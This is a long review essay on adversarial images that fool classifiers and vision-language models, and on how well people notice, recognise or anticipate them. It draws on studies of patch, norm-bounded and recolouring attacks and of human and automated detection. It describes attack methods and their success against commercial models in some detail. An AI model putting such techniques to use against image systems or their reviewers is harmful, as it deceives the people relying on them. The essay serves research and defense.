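# Whether humans can spot adversarial inputs that fool machine classifiers

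## What are adversarial inputs, and what is claimed for human reviewers?

A classifier is a program that takes an input, such as a photograph, and returns a label from a list, like "daisy", "school bus" or "speed limit 45". Most image classifiers are neural networks, which use the pixel values to compute a score for each label and return the label with the highest score. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, sets the rules behind those scores by adjusting millions of internal numbers, called weights, until the network labels a large collection of example pictures correctly.

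An adversarial input is one that somebody has chosen or altered so that a classifier labels it wrongly. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) defines the term more narrowly, as an ordinary example with a small change, chosen to mislead the model as much as possible, that makes it give a wrong answer with high confidence. In the paper's best-known example, GoogLeNet, a strong network of the time, labelled a photograph of a panda "gibbon" after a change that no viewer can see.

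A person who looks at the altered panda still sees a panda. A common proposal is therefore to have a person check the machine's work, on the grounds that people are robust to changes that fool models. Whether this works depends on what the person has to do and on the kind of adversarial input.

### The main kinds

The panda is an example of a norm-bounded perturbation, in which the attacker may change every pixel, but only up to a fixed limit, written ε (epsilon). An ordinary digital image stores each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so researchers often state the limit in steps of 1/255. An ε of 8 then means that no value changes by more than 8 steps. The limit makes experiments comparable. It also serves as a rough proxy for changes a person would not mind. It is rough because eight steps of noise are much more visible on a clear sky than on gravel.

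A patch attack instead limits the area that can be changed, and the attacker can change the pixels within that area by any amount. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (Zhou and Firestone, 2019) describes a patch attack called LaVAN, which can change a classifier's label from "daisy" to "jaguar" by altering as little as 2% of a photograph's pixels, near the border, without touching the flower. Patches also work on physical scenes, where a small colourful sticker beside a real banana can make a classifier give the label "toaster".

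Some attacks use fooling images, which are patterns that look meaningless to people but that a classifier confidently labels as objects. Examples include coloured static labelled "armadillo" and a set of oriented lines labelled "baseball". Natural adversarial images are unaltered photographs, so an attacker can find them rather than make them. Folke, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Explainable AI for Natural Adversarial Images*, describe them as images that algorithms confidently misclassify even though a human would not. Their test material included an accordion that the network labelled "breastplate".

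The last two kinds have no limit on pixel changes to protect the person's own judgement. An unrestricted attack may recolour a picture or regenerate all of it, provided its true label stays the same, which only people can check. A content forgery changes what the input appears to show, for instance by painting a tumour into a scan. A classifier that then reports a tumour has interpreted the scan much as a radiologist might. The radiologist may be fooled too, because the error is in how the scan represents the patient.

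Zhou and Firestone point out that an image counts as "adversarial" partly because no human is expected to give the machine's answer, and that surprisingly few researchers had tested this expectation on people.

### Why a tiny change can move a classifier

The simplest classifier is a linear one, which multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the products to get a score. Suppose the picture is 224 by 224 pixels, with three colour values per pixel. That makes 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers. An attacker who knows the weights can raise every value that has a positive weight by one step, 1/255 of the full range, and lower every value that has a negative weight by the same amount. All of these changes push the score in the same direction. If the weights have a mean absolute size of 0.01, the total push is

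150,528 × 1/255 × 0.01 ≈ 5.9

A logistic classifier converts the score into a probability, and a shift of 5.9 in the score can raise that probability from 5% to 95%. Each colour value changes by at most the smallest step an ordinary image file can record.

Goodfellow and colleagues give a general formula in which the score moves by ε × m × n, where m is the mean size of a weight and n is the number of values. The largest single change stays at ε however big the picture gets, but the effect on the score grows with n. Random noise of the same strength barely moves the score because its changes mostly cancel out. In the example above, if every weight has a size of exactly 0.01, random one-step changes would typically move the score by about 0.015, nearly 400 times less than the attacker's changes would. A model can therefore do well on grainy photographs and still be vulnerable to someone who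 knows in which direction to change each value.

Goodfellow and colleagues applied the same method to real networks and called it the fast gradient sign method. It calculates whether raising or lowering each value would increase the network's error, then moves the value by ε in that direction. They tested it on handwritten digits with ε at a quarter of the full range, a visible change that still left the digits easy for people to read. The error rate of a linear model that distinguished 3s from 7s rose from 1.6% to 99%. A deeper network, tested on all ten digits, misclassified 89.4% of the altered images.

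They concluded that deep networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear ones, but this conclusion has not held up so well. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested it directly by working out where a network stops being linear as one moves away from an image. The original and altered images lay in different linear regions, and the network was significantly less linear in the attack direction than in a random one. The arithmetic of many small pushes is still correct for linear models and gives a decent intuition for why inputs with many values are vulnerable, but it does not explain what in a picture the pushes act on.

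### Patterns that people ignore

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed that adversarial inputs exploit real patterns in the data. Classifiers are trained only for accuracy, so they learn to use any pattern that predicts the label, whether or not a person can perceive it.

In their definitions, the label y is +1 or −1, and a feature f assigns a number to each image x. A feature is useful if it correlates with the true label, meaning that y·f(x) is positive on average. It is robustly useful if that average stays positive even after an attacker makes the permitted change to each image that minimizes y·f(x). Useful features that fail this second test are "non-robust". They help classify ordinary images, but an attacker can make them indicate the wrong label.

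In their main experiment, Ilyas and colleagues assigned a target class to each training picture in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. They altered each picture slightly until an ordinary classifier gave it the target label, then filed it under that label. To a person, the resulting training set looks mislabelled throughout, with pictures of dogs filed under "cat", for example. They trained a new classifier on this set and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels. It got 63.3% right when the targets were drawn at random and 43.7% when they were fixed class by class (all dogs become cats, say). Guessing would give 10%, and normal training gives 95.3%.

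The 43.7% figure is more telling, even though it looks low. In that version, everything a person could see in the training pictures consistently pointed to the wrong class, so anything the classifier learned that was true of real cats must have come from patterns people cannot see. If that is right, the reviewer and the classifier use partly different evidence, and looking harder at the picture will not show the reviewer those patterns. The account also explains why an attack built on one model often works on another, since two models trained on similar data will learn similar patterns. A footnote allows for other causes, because another researcher had already built adversarial examples that do not rely on such patterns.

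Later work has mostly accepted the experiment and disputed what it means. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, tested whether the patterns are useful outside ordinary training with labels. They trained networks on pictures that contained only non-robust patterns, using ordinary training and three other methods, such as having the network fill in masked parts of an image. Then they measured how accurately a simple classifier could work from what each network had learned. On CIFAR-10, in the worst of the four methods, non-robust patterns kept about 31% of the accuracy that the full pictures gave, while robust patterns kept about 79%. Li and colleagues call the non-robust patterns "paradigm-wise shortcuts", closer to a planted trigger than to a real property of cats. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) had taken a different view, arguing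 that some patterns that look like noise are entangled with ones people do use, and so may be easier to interpret than they appear, which affects whether people can hope to guess a fooled machine's answer.

A rival account attributes adversarial vulnerability to superposition, in which a network packs more features into a layer than the layer has dimensions. The features then overlap, so activating one partly activates others. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, found that adversarial inputs activated many overlapping features at once. They also found about twice as much overlap in an ordinary model as in an adversarially trained one, which is trained on adversarial inputs to make it harder to fool. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) presents the idea as a complement to earlier explanations,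 arguing that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability but not necessary.

Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, tried to join the two accounts using a toy network that had to represent 100 features in 20 dimensions. Adversarial training made the network drop exactly the 70 features that Elimadi had designed to be non-robust. But the design also made those features thirty times weaker than the others, so the result is less surprising than it sounds. The network also reconstructed numbers rather than classifying pictures. Elimadi describes the origins of adversarial examples as an open area of research, which still seems fair.

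### Are current models still vulnerable?

Zhou and Firestone, and Folke and colleagues, worked with networks designed in 2016 or earlier, but the problem persists in newer models. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, attacked six current commercial models that answer questions about pictures, without access to the models' internals.

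Zhao and colleagues' attack starts with two photographs, a source and a target. It alters the source in 300 small steps so that crops of it come to resemble the target in the internal representations of four publicly available image encoders, which are programs that turn a picture into a list of numbers. No colour value may change by more than ε. The researchers then sent the altered photograph to the commercial model, and GPT-6.1 Sol scored whether the model's response conveyed the meaning of the target.

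| Model | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 | ε = 16, 1,000 image pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 13% | 44% | 60–69% | 53% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 20% | 51% | 61–69% | 52% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 19% | 49% | 58–76% | 61% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 20% | 69% | 94–100% | 88% |
| Grok 4.7 | 57% | 98% | 98–100% | 97% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | not reported | not reported | 97% | not reported |

Except in the last column, the rates are based on 100 image pairs. Ranges appear where the paper reports several figures for what appear to be the same settings, and for GPT-6 Luna those figures span 18 points. Differences of a few points between models therefore mean little. The criterion for success is also fairly generous. If only responses containing every human-written keyword for the target are counted, the rates at ε = 16 in the paper's main comparison fall to 20% for GPT-6 Astra, 16% for GPT-6.1 Sol and 48% for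 Claude Sonnet 5.5. The results also come from a single paper testing its own attack, on models that the providers keep updating.

Even after those deductions, the best models of 2026 often describe an attacker's target picture instead of the original when an outsider has altered the image. Extra reasoning does not seem to prevent this. The attack succeeded in 98% of cases on the older reasoning model GPT-o3, which sometimes remarked on suspicious artefacts and then described the target anyway. Automatically cleaning the image helped more, depending on the method. Without any defence, the attack succeeded in 99% of cases on GPT-4o, 67% on Claude 3.7 and 97% on Gemini 2.5. Recompressing the file left those rates at 97%, 68% and 82%. A mild clean-up by a diffusion model, a kind of image generator, cut them to 72%, 20% and 56%, and a heavy one, which comes close to regenerating the image, cut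 all three to 8% or less.

A larger ε makes the attack stronger but also makes the changes more visible to people. At ε = 4 the attack mostly fails, except on Grok 4.7, so an attacker without inside access has some reason to make changes that may be visible. Even at ε = 16, though, participants in the paper's small viewing test missed more than half of the altered pictures.

### The claim for human reviewers

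Folke and colleagues note that engineers have found it hard to build classifiers that resist adversarial images, or that at least report low confidence when they misclassify one. They write that human oversight "might mitigate this weakness" if people could "catch and veto such cases". To do this, they argue, a person must understand the system well enough to predict when it is likely to err.

There is also reason to doubt that people meet the condition. By default, people seem to assume that a classifier perceives what they perceive. People are attractive as reviewers because adversarial images don't fool them, but on this argument, an image that doesn't fool a person also gives that person no hint that it might fool the machine.

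Zhou and Firestone also suggest that humans could play a role in "defending" (their quotation marks) against attacks. They base this on how well people guessed which label a machine had given to an adversarial image. They imagine someone who sees odd marks on a speed-limit sign and suspects tampering. The machine could plausibly misread the sign as only a few other numbers, so the person has a fair chance of guessing which one. In the same discussion they call adversarial images "a dangerous and alarming development", and they do not claim that human intuition makes them safe.

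Both papers tested whether people could predict a machine's answer, which is only one of the abilities a reviewer might need. Neither paper put a person in charge of a stream of real decisions.

### Noticing, recognition and anticipation

Noticing means correctly judging that someone has altered an input. Recognition means giving the input its true label, whether or not one notices the alteration. Anticipation means predicting that a machine will misclassify the input, or predicting which wrong label it will give.

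The altered panda shows that a person can recognize what is in an image without being able to detect tampering or predict the machine's answer. Asked what the photograph shows, a person correctly says "a panda". Asked whether anyone has tampered with it, the same person can only guess. Zhou and Firestone note that in many images of this type, the change is too small to alter the value of any pixel as a monitor displays it, so it isn't visible on the screen. Asked what the machine will answer, the person will most likely say "panda" again. Zhou and Firestone doubt that people could see the gibbon in this picture even if they had to choose between two labels.

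The same photograph can illustrate other combinations. If someone adds a garish patch to one corner, the person notices the tampering at once and still recognises the panda, but may have no idea what label the patch produces. If a colleague mentions that this classifier tends to fail on pandas in deep shade, the person can correctly expect an error on a shaded picture without noticing any alteration, perhaps because there was none.

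The ability a reviewer needs depends on how the review is organised. In independent review, the person labels the input before seeing the machine's label. Recognition is enough here, because a disagreement between the two labels reveals a possible problem. However, a person has to judge every input, which removes much of the reason for having a classifier. In assisted review, the person sees the machine's label first. Recognition can still be enough, provided the person examines the input and trusts what they see over the machine's label.

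Many systems handle too much material for people to review all of it, so they send a reviewer only the cases in which the machine reports low confidence. If an attack produces a wrong answer with high confidence, the reviewer never sees the picture, even if they would easily have recognised it, unless somebody notices the tampering or anticipates the failure in some other way.

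## Can people see that an image has been altered?

An experiment on whether people notice alterations has to include clean pictures as well as altered ones. A participant who calls every picture altered will catch every attack but would be useless as a reviewer. The experiment therefore has to measure both the share of altered pictures that people flag and the share of clean pictures that they flag by mistake, which is the false-alarm rate.

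The share of people who notice an alteration ranges from almost none to almost all. Much of this variation comes from the kind of attack, and some of the rest comes from the design of the test.

### Small changes spread over the whole image

Zhao and colleagues, whose attack makes current commercial models describe the wrong picture, ran two small tests with human viewers. In the first, participants knew they were looking for alterations. They labelled 25 altered and 25 clean pictures, shown in random order, as "perturbed" or "clean", so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

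| | ε = 16 | ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Altered pictures flagged | 42% | 27.4% |
| Clean pictures flagged by mistake | 2% | 6.9% |
| All pictures judged correctly | 70% | 60% |

The first two rows are averages over ten groups of users, and the last row follows from them.

People clearly saw something. At ε = 16 they flagged altered pictures 21 times as often as clean ones, and at ε = 8 about four times as often. But they were also very cautious, and caution lowers the number of attacks caught. Signal detection theory, a standard tool in the study of perception, separates the two. It assumes that every picture gives the viewer some impression of having been altered, that these impressions follow a normal curve for clean pictures and another of the same width for altered ones, and that the viewer says "altered" when the impression passes a personal threshold. The distance between the two curves,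 d′, measures how well the viewer can tell them apart:

d′ = z(share of altered pictures flagged) − z(share of clean pictures flagged)

Here z converts a proportion into standard deviations. At ε = 16 this gives −0.20 − (−2.05) = 1.85, and at ε = 8 it gives −0.60 − (−1.48) = 0.88. A viewer with a d′ of 1.85 who put the threshold halfway between the curves would catch about 82% of the altered pictures and wrongly flag about 18% of the clean ones. With a d′ of 0.88, those figures would be 67% and 33%. These are rough estimates because they come from group averages, but they suggest that the 42% partly reflects viewers' reluctance to call a picture altered. A more suspicious reviewer would catch more altered pictures but also flag more clean ones, and the extra false alarms would be hard to accept where attacks are rare.

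The second test compared four attacks, all at ε = 16. Ten participants each saw 40 pictures, ten from each attack and all of them altered, but Zhao and colleagues told them that exactly half were altered and asked them to pick the 20 that looked most altered. The participants picked 84% of the pictures made by AnyAttack, 54% of those by SSA-CWA, 30% of those by M-Attack and 32% of those by its successor M-Attack-V2, the attack used in the first test.

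These percentages can only rank the attacks; they are not detection rates. The test used 40 pictures, ten per attack, and each participant had to pick 20, so the average had to be 50%. Each attack would have scored around 50% if all four had been obvious, or if all four had been invisible. The test also included no clean pictures, so it has no false-alarm rate. AnyAttack looked the most altered, followed by SSA-CWA. The two versions of M-Attack looked less altered, with no meaningful difference between them.

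The ranking is still informative because all four attacks obeyed the same limit. On average, SSA-CWA changed each colour value by about 15 steps, AnyAttack by about 14, M-Attack-V2 by about 10 and M-Attack by about 8. The attacks that made larger average changes looked more altered, but participants picked AnyAttack's pictures far more often than SSA-CWA's, even though AnyAttack's average change was slightly smaller. Two attacks with the same ε can differ a lot in visibility, because the pattern of the changes matters as well as their size.

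### Patches

Early adversarial patches were garish stickers that anyone could see. Dutta and Zhang (2025), in *IAP*, describe a square patch that covers 14% of the picture but is designed to be invisible.

The method first chooses where to put the square. For each possible position, it adds up the following quantity over all the pixels inside:

J ÷ Sens

J measures how much the classifier relies on that part of the picture for the correct label. Sens measures how easily a person would see a change there. The method calculates Sens as the reciprocal of the local variation in colour, so it is high in a clear sky and low in gravel or foliage. The position with the highest total is one that the classifier relies on and that has enough texture to hide the changes. The method then alters the pixels step by step, making larger changes where Sens is low. It changes a pixel's three colour values together,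 so that the pixel gets lighter or darker but keeps its base colour.

On four ordinary image classifiers, whose internals the attacker knew, this produced the label "toaster" for more than 99% of the test photographs.

Dutta and Zhang then showed pairs of pictures to 28 people with a background in machine learning, 82% of whom already knew about adversarial examples. Each person saw 20 pairs, with an altered picture beside a clean one. Ten pairs used the new patch and ten used a comparison attack. Participants could answer that the left picture looked adversarial, the right one did, both did, or neither did. They correctly identified the altered picture in 4.2% of the pairs with the new patch and 94.5% of the pairs with the comparison attack.

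The comparison attack was a standard norm-bounded attack confined to the same square, with ε = 16. Dutta and Zhang also tested two garish stickers against classifiers, but neither was used for this comparison. The same limit hid more than half of Zhao and colleagues' altered pictures but almost none here, where viewers had a clean picture alongside for comparison.

The 4.2% is well below the 25% expected from choosing at random among the four answers, so participants were evidently not guessing. Presumably most of them answered that both pictures looked clean, which they could do even if they faintly suspected one. Making them choose between left and right, with a chance level of 50%, could have shown whether such suspicions were accurate. The obvious alterations in the other ten pairs may also have taught people to expect something obvious. And because every pair contained an altered picture,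 the study could not measure how often people report an alteration when both pictures are clean.

The figure is therefore best read as a lower bound on what people could see. Even so, these trained viewers almost never picked out the patch, although they had been told what to look for and had a clean picture next to the altered one. Expertise does not always help radiologists spot forged scans either.

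### Recoloured and regenerated images

The definition of an unrestricted attack doesn't limit the size of the changes, but many papers that propose such attacks call the changes imperceptible. In *SCOOTER*, Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025) tested six of these attacks with 346 participants recruited online, 50 to 74 per attack.

Each participant rated 106 pictures, one at a time, on a five-point scale from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real"), with 0 for "unsure". The set contained 50 real photographs, 50 pictures altered by a single attack and six attention checks. Before rating them, participants had to pass a colour-vision test and then a comprehension check, which required them to pick the altered picture in at least five of six pairs. The researchers made the pictures for this check by hand with an online photo editor to avoid training people on any particular attack.

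The comprehension check excluded 117 people, which biases the sample towards those who are good at spotting edits. The effect may be small. In one of the six studies, Fazlija and colleagues also collected ratings from seven people who got only four pairs right, and including them changed the mean rating of altered pictures from −1.67 to −1.65.

Three of the attacks (SemAdv, cAdv and NCF) change the image's colours, and the other three (DiffAttack, AdvPP and ACA) use a diffusion model to recreate the image with slight changes.

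| Attack | What it typically does to the picture | Success against the classifier | Mean rating, altered | Mean rating, real | Altered pictures flagged by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemAdv | shifts hue and saturation, often towards grey | 14% | −1.06 | 0.92 | 89% |
| cAdv | adds distinct patches of colour | 31% | −1.67 | 0.92 | 90% |
| NCF | recolours whole regions strongly | 92% | −1.69 | 1.03 | 95% |
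| DiffAttack | smooths textures, distorts written text | 45% | −1.39 | 1.00 | 89% |
| AdvPP | sharpens edges, deforms the background | 8% | −0.52 | 0.59 | 29% |
| ACA | produces a new, more abstract picture | 43% | −1.16 | 0.72 | 61% |

Participants could tell the altered pictures from the real ones for every attack. AdvPP's alterations were the hardest to spot, but the mean ratings for real and altered pictures still differed by 1.11 points on a scale that spans 4. For NCF, they differed by 2.72 points.

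#### How to show that a change is invisible

Fazlija and colleagues analysed the ratings with an equivalence test. The more familiar test for a difference checks whether the data rule out Δ = 0, where Δ is the mean rating of real photographs minus the mean rating of altered ones. If the data don't rule this out, it doesn't follow that people cannot tell the pictures apart.

A non-significant difference doesn't prove that an alteration is invisible. Suppose a small study finds Δ = 0.3 with a standard error of 0.2. The ratio is 1.5, which gives a p-value of about 0.13, so the difference is not statistically significant. But a true difference of 0.6 fits these data exactly as well as a true difference of zero, and the study is too small to distinguish between them. Testing fewer people makes a non-significant result more likely, even when people can see the alteration.

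An equivalence test puts the burden of proof on the person who claims that the change is invisible. Researchers choose a margin in advance, here 0.2 rating points, and assume that the true difference is larger than that. They may claim equivalence only if the data rule out both Δ < −0.2 and Δ > 0.2. The small study above fails because its estimate lies outside the margin. A bigger study that found Δ = 0.05 with a standard error of 0.05 would pass, because its estimate is three standard errors below 0.2 and five above −0.2.

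Fazlija and colleagues based the margin of 0.2 on a simulation. For each of their first three attacks, they drew 50 million random groups of 50 participants and recorded how much the mean rating of real photographs varied between groups. The widest range was 0.75 to 1.11. The margin reflects ordinary noise in the ratings, not a known threshold of human vision. The exact margin hardly matters with gaps this large.

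All six attacks failed the test. A failed equivalence test does not by itself prove that people can see a change, because failing to reject a hypothesis does not prove it true. But the p-value for Δ > 0.2 was 1.000 for every attack, so the opposite test, which assumes that the gap is no larger than 0.2, would overwhelmingly reject that assumption.

Fazlija and colleagues also include this margin in a formal definition of an unrestricted adversarial example. People must still give the altered picture the same label, the picture must fool the model, and its mean rating must differ from that of real pictures by no more than the margin. None of the six attacks meets the rating condition. The study did not check whether people would give the pictures the same labels, because participants did not name the objects they saw.

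#### Success, visibility and false suspicion

People most easily saw the changes made by the attack that fooled the classifier most often, and had the most trouble seeing those made by the attack that fooled it least often. A seventh study fits the same pattern. It tested GA-DMI-FSA, an attack that stops altering a picture once the changes fool a separate group of models. The attack fooled the target classifier with only 108 of 2,966 pictures (3.6%), and people rated those at −0.52, compared with 0.49 for real ones. It also failed the equivalence test.

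Among the six main attacks in Fazlija and colleagues' study, the more successful ones tended to produce pictures that looked more altered, though the researchers describe success and imperceptibility as uncorrelated. The rank correlation between success and how altered the pictures looked is 0.83, or 0.71 if one uses the gap between altered and real pictures. Six attacks are too few to be sure that there is a trade-off. Within each attack, pictures that fooled more of four other classifiers were not consistently easier or harder to spot (correlations between −0.16 and 0.08), so any trade-off is between methods rather than between individual pictures made by the same method.

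The subtler attacks also made people distrust real photographs. The mean rating of real pictures was around 0.9 to 1.0 in four of the studies, but 0.59 alongside AdvPP, 0.72 alongside ACA and 0.49 alongside GA-DMI-FSA. Participants also took longer over AdvPP and ACA, at a little over 8 seconds per picture instead of about 6. In Zhao and colleagues' first test, people likewise made more false alarms when ε fell from 16 to 8, and they caught fewer altered pictures. A subtle attack can therefore make a reviewer slower and less accurate on unaltered pictures.

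### Can software judge visibility instead?

Testing with people is slow and cost about £215 per attack in the SCOOTER studies, so most papers on new attacks rely on automatic measures of how much an image has changed. The SCOOTER results give little reason to trust those measures.

Some of these measures compare a set of altered pictures with a set of real ones. The Fréchet distance, for example, uses a neural network to turn each picture into a list of numbers, and compares the averages and spreads of the two sets. A lower distance should mean more realistic pictures. NCF, whose pictures people found the most obviously altered, had by far the lowest distance at 147, while AdvPP, whose pictures people found the most convincing, had the highest at 1,865. When Fazlija and colleagues combined eight measures into one score, NCF again came first, and AdvPP and ACA came last.

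Part of this reversal is probably an artefact of unequal set sizes. The Fréchet distance tends to be higher for small sets of pictures, and the researchers could use only pictures that had fooled the classifier, which left about 2,700 for NCF but only about 240 for AdvPP.

Other measures compare each altered picture with its own original, which avoids that problem. Fazlija and colleagues tested 15 of them against the human ratings. The best overall, TOPIQ, had a correlation with the ratings of 0.46 for SemAdv, 0.27 for DiffAttack, and between −0.06 and 0.14 for the other four attacks. Noise in the human ratings explains some of the weak correlations. Each NCF picture in the analysis had fewer than two ratings on average, so even a perfect measure would have correlated weakly with them. But each AdvPP picture had about ten ratings, and TOPIQ's correlation was still only 0.10.

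Dutta and Zhang's results support such measures somewhat more. They used structural similarity (SSIM), which is 1 for identical pictures. For one of their classifiers, the patch area scored 0.94 with the invisible patch and 0.79 with the comparison attack, so the score was higher for the attack that people found harder to see. But the scores couldn't have predicted the size of the difference in detection rates, which were 4.2% for the invisible patch and 94.5% for the comparison attack. In the SCOOTER data, SSIM was the worst of the 15 measures for SemAdv, with a correlation of 0.07.

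#### AI models as detectors

Another approach is to ask an AI model whether a picture looks altered. Fazlija and colleagues gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, instructions based on those for the human participants and had it rate every picture on the same scale. It rated 95.8% of the real photographs as real. For four of the six attacks, it flagged about 90% or more of the altered pictures. Each picture cost less than a fifth of a cent to rate.

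GPT-4o did much worse on the two attacks that had also made people less confident, flagging 61% of ACA's pictures and only 29% of AdvPP's. Its mean rating for AdvPP was +0.50, on the "real" side of the scale, while the human mean was −0.52. GPT-4o could therefore work as an inexpensive first filter for crude recolouring, but it would miss most of the subtler alterations, including many that people find suspicious.

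GPT-4o is old by 2026 standards, so its score is weak evidence about newer models. The later GPT-o3 sometimes zoomed in on a suspect area of Zhao and colleagues' pictures and was still fooled, but the researchers had asked it only to describe the pictures. A model asked directly about tampering might do better.

Some programs are also built to find or remove adversarial patches. Dutta and Zhang ran patched pictures through six of them and checked whether the classifier still gave the attacker's label. An early, garish type of patch still produced that label in 0% to 47% of cases, depending on the program, while the invisible patch did so in 79% to 100%. Many such programs search for the region that most influences the classifier's response, but in about 70% of the pictures with invisible patches, the most influential spot lay outside the patch.

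The comparison attack got past five of the six programs in 68% to 96% of cases, yet people spotted it in 94.5% of pairs. A human viewer with a clean copy of the picture would have added a lot to the automatic defences against this attack, but almost nothing against the invisible patch.

### Why do the results differ so much?

Whether people notice an alteration depends partly on the kind of change. People know roughly what colour a lizard or a wall should be, so they can spot unnatural colouring without seeing the original. But they don't know exactly how bright each pebble in a gravel path should be, so they don't notice when the invisible patch changes that brightness. Noise over a whole picture is easier to see than the patch but harder to see than unnatural colouring, because it covers both smooth and rough areas.

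Visibility also depends on how strong the alteration is. In *Transferable Attack against Face Swapping in an Extended Space*, Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) studied alterations that protect portraits from face-swapping software. Raising the limit on an earlier method from about 5 steps to about 13 increased its success from 12% to 49%, but made the noise more noticeable. Their own method keeps the limit at about 5 steps, adds less noise texture to smooth areas and also changes the apparent lighting of the face. Like Dutta and Zhang's patch, it gains strength from changes that people tend not to mind. A reviewer who has learned to look for grainy noise may miss this kind of attack.

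The choice of target model may also have made the SCOOTER pictures easier to spot. Fazlija and colleagues attacked an adversarially trained model built to resist changes of up to 4 steps per colour value, and chose photographs that it classified with high confidence. An attack has to change such pictures more to fool the model. Fazlija and colleagues suggest this as one reason the recoloured pictures looked cruder than the samples in the original papers. They also suggest that the original authors may have picked flattering samples. They did not collect ratings for pictures made against an ordinary model, so the size of the effect is unknown. Dutta and Zhang's viewers, by contrast, judged patches made for ordinary models, which are much easier to fool.

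Detection should be easier when pictures are shown in pairs than when they are shown singly. Under the same signal detection model, viewers with a d′ of 1.85, the estimate for Zhao and colleagues' test at ε = 16, would pick the altered picture from a pair about 90% of the time if they had to choose one. That is close to the 94.5% in Dutta and Zhang's comparison pairs, although the attacks and the viewers were different. Pairing therefore helps explain why the same ε looked so much more visible in one paper than in the other. It also makes the result for the invisible patch more striking, since those viewers saw pairs and still failed. Reviewers at work will seldom have a clean copy to compare, so the single-picture results are a more realistic guide for them.

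Finally, two of the three teams were testing their own attacks. Zhao and colleagues therefore had an interest in low detection rates, as did Dutta and Zhang, who also chose the comparison attack and the answer options. Fazlija and colleagues tested no attack of their own, but they were promoting a method for human testing, and the case for it is stronger if published claims of invisibility are wrong. I expect that interest to affect a borderline result more than it would affect a gap of one to three rating points.

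## Do people still recognise what the classifier gets wrong?

Recognition does not require noticing, and the case for human review rests mostly on it.

In an early test, described in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2016), Papernot and colleagues altered handwritten digits until a neural network misread them. People still read the digits correctly. But a correct answer doesn't show that an alteration had no effect on the person. It might have made them slower or less sure, or made another answer more tempting without changing their choice. Later experiments designed to detect such effects found them.

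How much a perturbation affects people depends heavily on the model the attacker used to make it. People are slightly influenced by perturbations made with ordinary models and usually still give the right label, but perturbations made with adversarially trained models can change what they report seeing.

### Brief glimpses

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, showed 38 people pictures for about a fifteenth of a second each, followed by a burst of high-contrast noise. Participants chose between two labels: cat or dog, spider or snake, broccoli or cabbage. With so little time, people make some mistakes even on clean pictures, so a small extra influence shows up as a change in accuracy. The researchers also thought a brief glimpse would leave the brain less time to use its feedback connections, which the networks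 they attacked lack.

They made the perturbations strong enough to see (ε = 32) and computed them against ten networks at once. Each network had an extra first layer that blurred the picture towards the edges, roughly as the eye does.

Any strong noise makes a briefly seen picture harder to recognise, so a fall in people's accuracy would prove little by itself. As a control, the researchers turned the same perturbation upside down before adding it to the picture. The flipped version has the same strength and nearly the same statistics, but its details no longer line up with those of the picture. On two networks not used to make the attacks, the original perturbations succeeded 57% to 89% of the time, while the flipped ones changed fewer than 1.5% of predictions.

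The perturbation's orientation also affected people's accuracy. In the cat and dog sessions, 22 of 35 people were less accurate with the upright perturbation than with the flipped one, as were 16 of 24 for spiders and snakes and 23 of 32 for vegetables. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports what appears to be the same experiment, with matching numbers of participants in each group, and puts the increase in the error rate at 4 to 9 percentage points.

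The flipped control rules out that people were simply struggling with noise of that strength. But an upright perturbation may happen to obscure the parts of a cat that distinguish it from a dog, while the flipped version obscures something less important. People would then make more mistakes without seeing anything dog-like.

To test this, Elsayed and colleagues added trials with no correct answer. They might show an aeroplane altered towards "dog" and ask whether it was a cat or a dog. An aeroplane has no cat features to hide, so obscuring cannot explain a preference for "dog". People chose the attacker's label more than half the time in all three groups. The preference was statistically significant in quicker answers but not in slower ones.

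Perturbed images mislead people much less when there is no time limit. Veerabadran and colleagues repeated the cat and dog task online with 50 people who could look for as long as they liked. The error rate was 13.5% with the upright perturbation and 8.9% with the flipped one. The difference is real, though the researchers accept that obscured detail may explain part of it. Even with the strong upright perturbation, people identified more than 86% of the pictures correctly.

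### A bias is not a wrong label

Veerabadran and colleagues then tested whether much weaker perturbations (ε from 2 to 16) influence people who have no time limit. Asking people what the picture showed would not have worked, because the object in it almost completely determines their answer.

Participants saw two altered versions of the same picture side by side. For example, one copy of a picture of an omelette might be altered towards "cat" and the other towards "truck", and the participant had to say which looked more like a cat. Because the copies differed only in their perturbations, the omelette itself could not favour either answer. Both copies stayed on the screen until the participant chose.

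In other blocks of trials, participants had to say which copy looked more like a truck. This prevented anyone from scoring above 50% overall by always picking the more distorted copy, because that choice would be right for one question and wrong for the other.

The researchers also ran two other versions of the experiment. In one, both copies showed, say, a cat, with one altered to look more cat-like to the networks and the other less. Asking which copy is more cat-like makes more sense when both show a cat, but the attack might work merely by sharpening one copy and blurring the other. In the second version, one copy carried the perturbation and the other carried its mirror image, which was equally strong but made the picture look less distorted. A separate check indicated that people were not choosing based on distortion.

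| Two copies of the same picture | Participants | Choices that followed the attack (95% interval, all values of ε) |
|---|---|---|
| Towards its own class, and away from it | 389 | 53–55% |
| Towards another class, and the same perturbation mirrored | 396 | 55–57% |
| Towards one other class, and towards a second | 389 | 55–57% |

Guessing would give 50%. The bias grew with ε in all three versions. In the omelette version, people followed the attack on 52% of trials at ε = 2, so they must have followed it on roughly 57% of trials, on average, at the three larger values of ε to produce the overall result. A network not used to make the perturbations followed the attack on 85.3% of trials at ε = 2.

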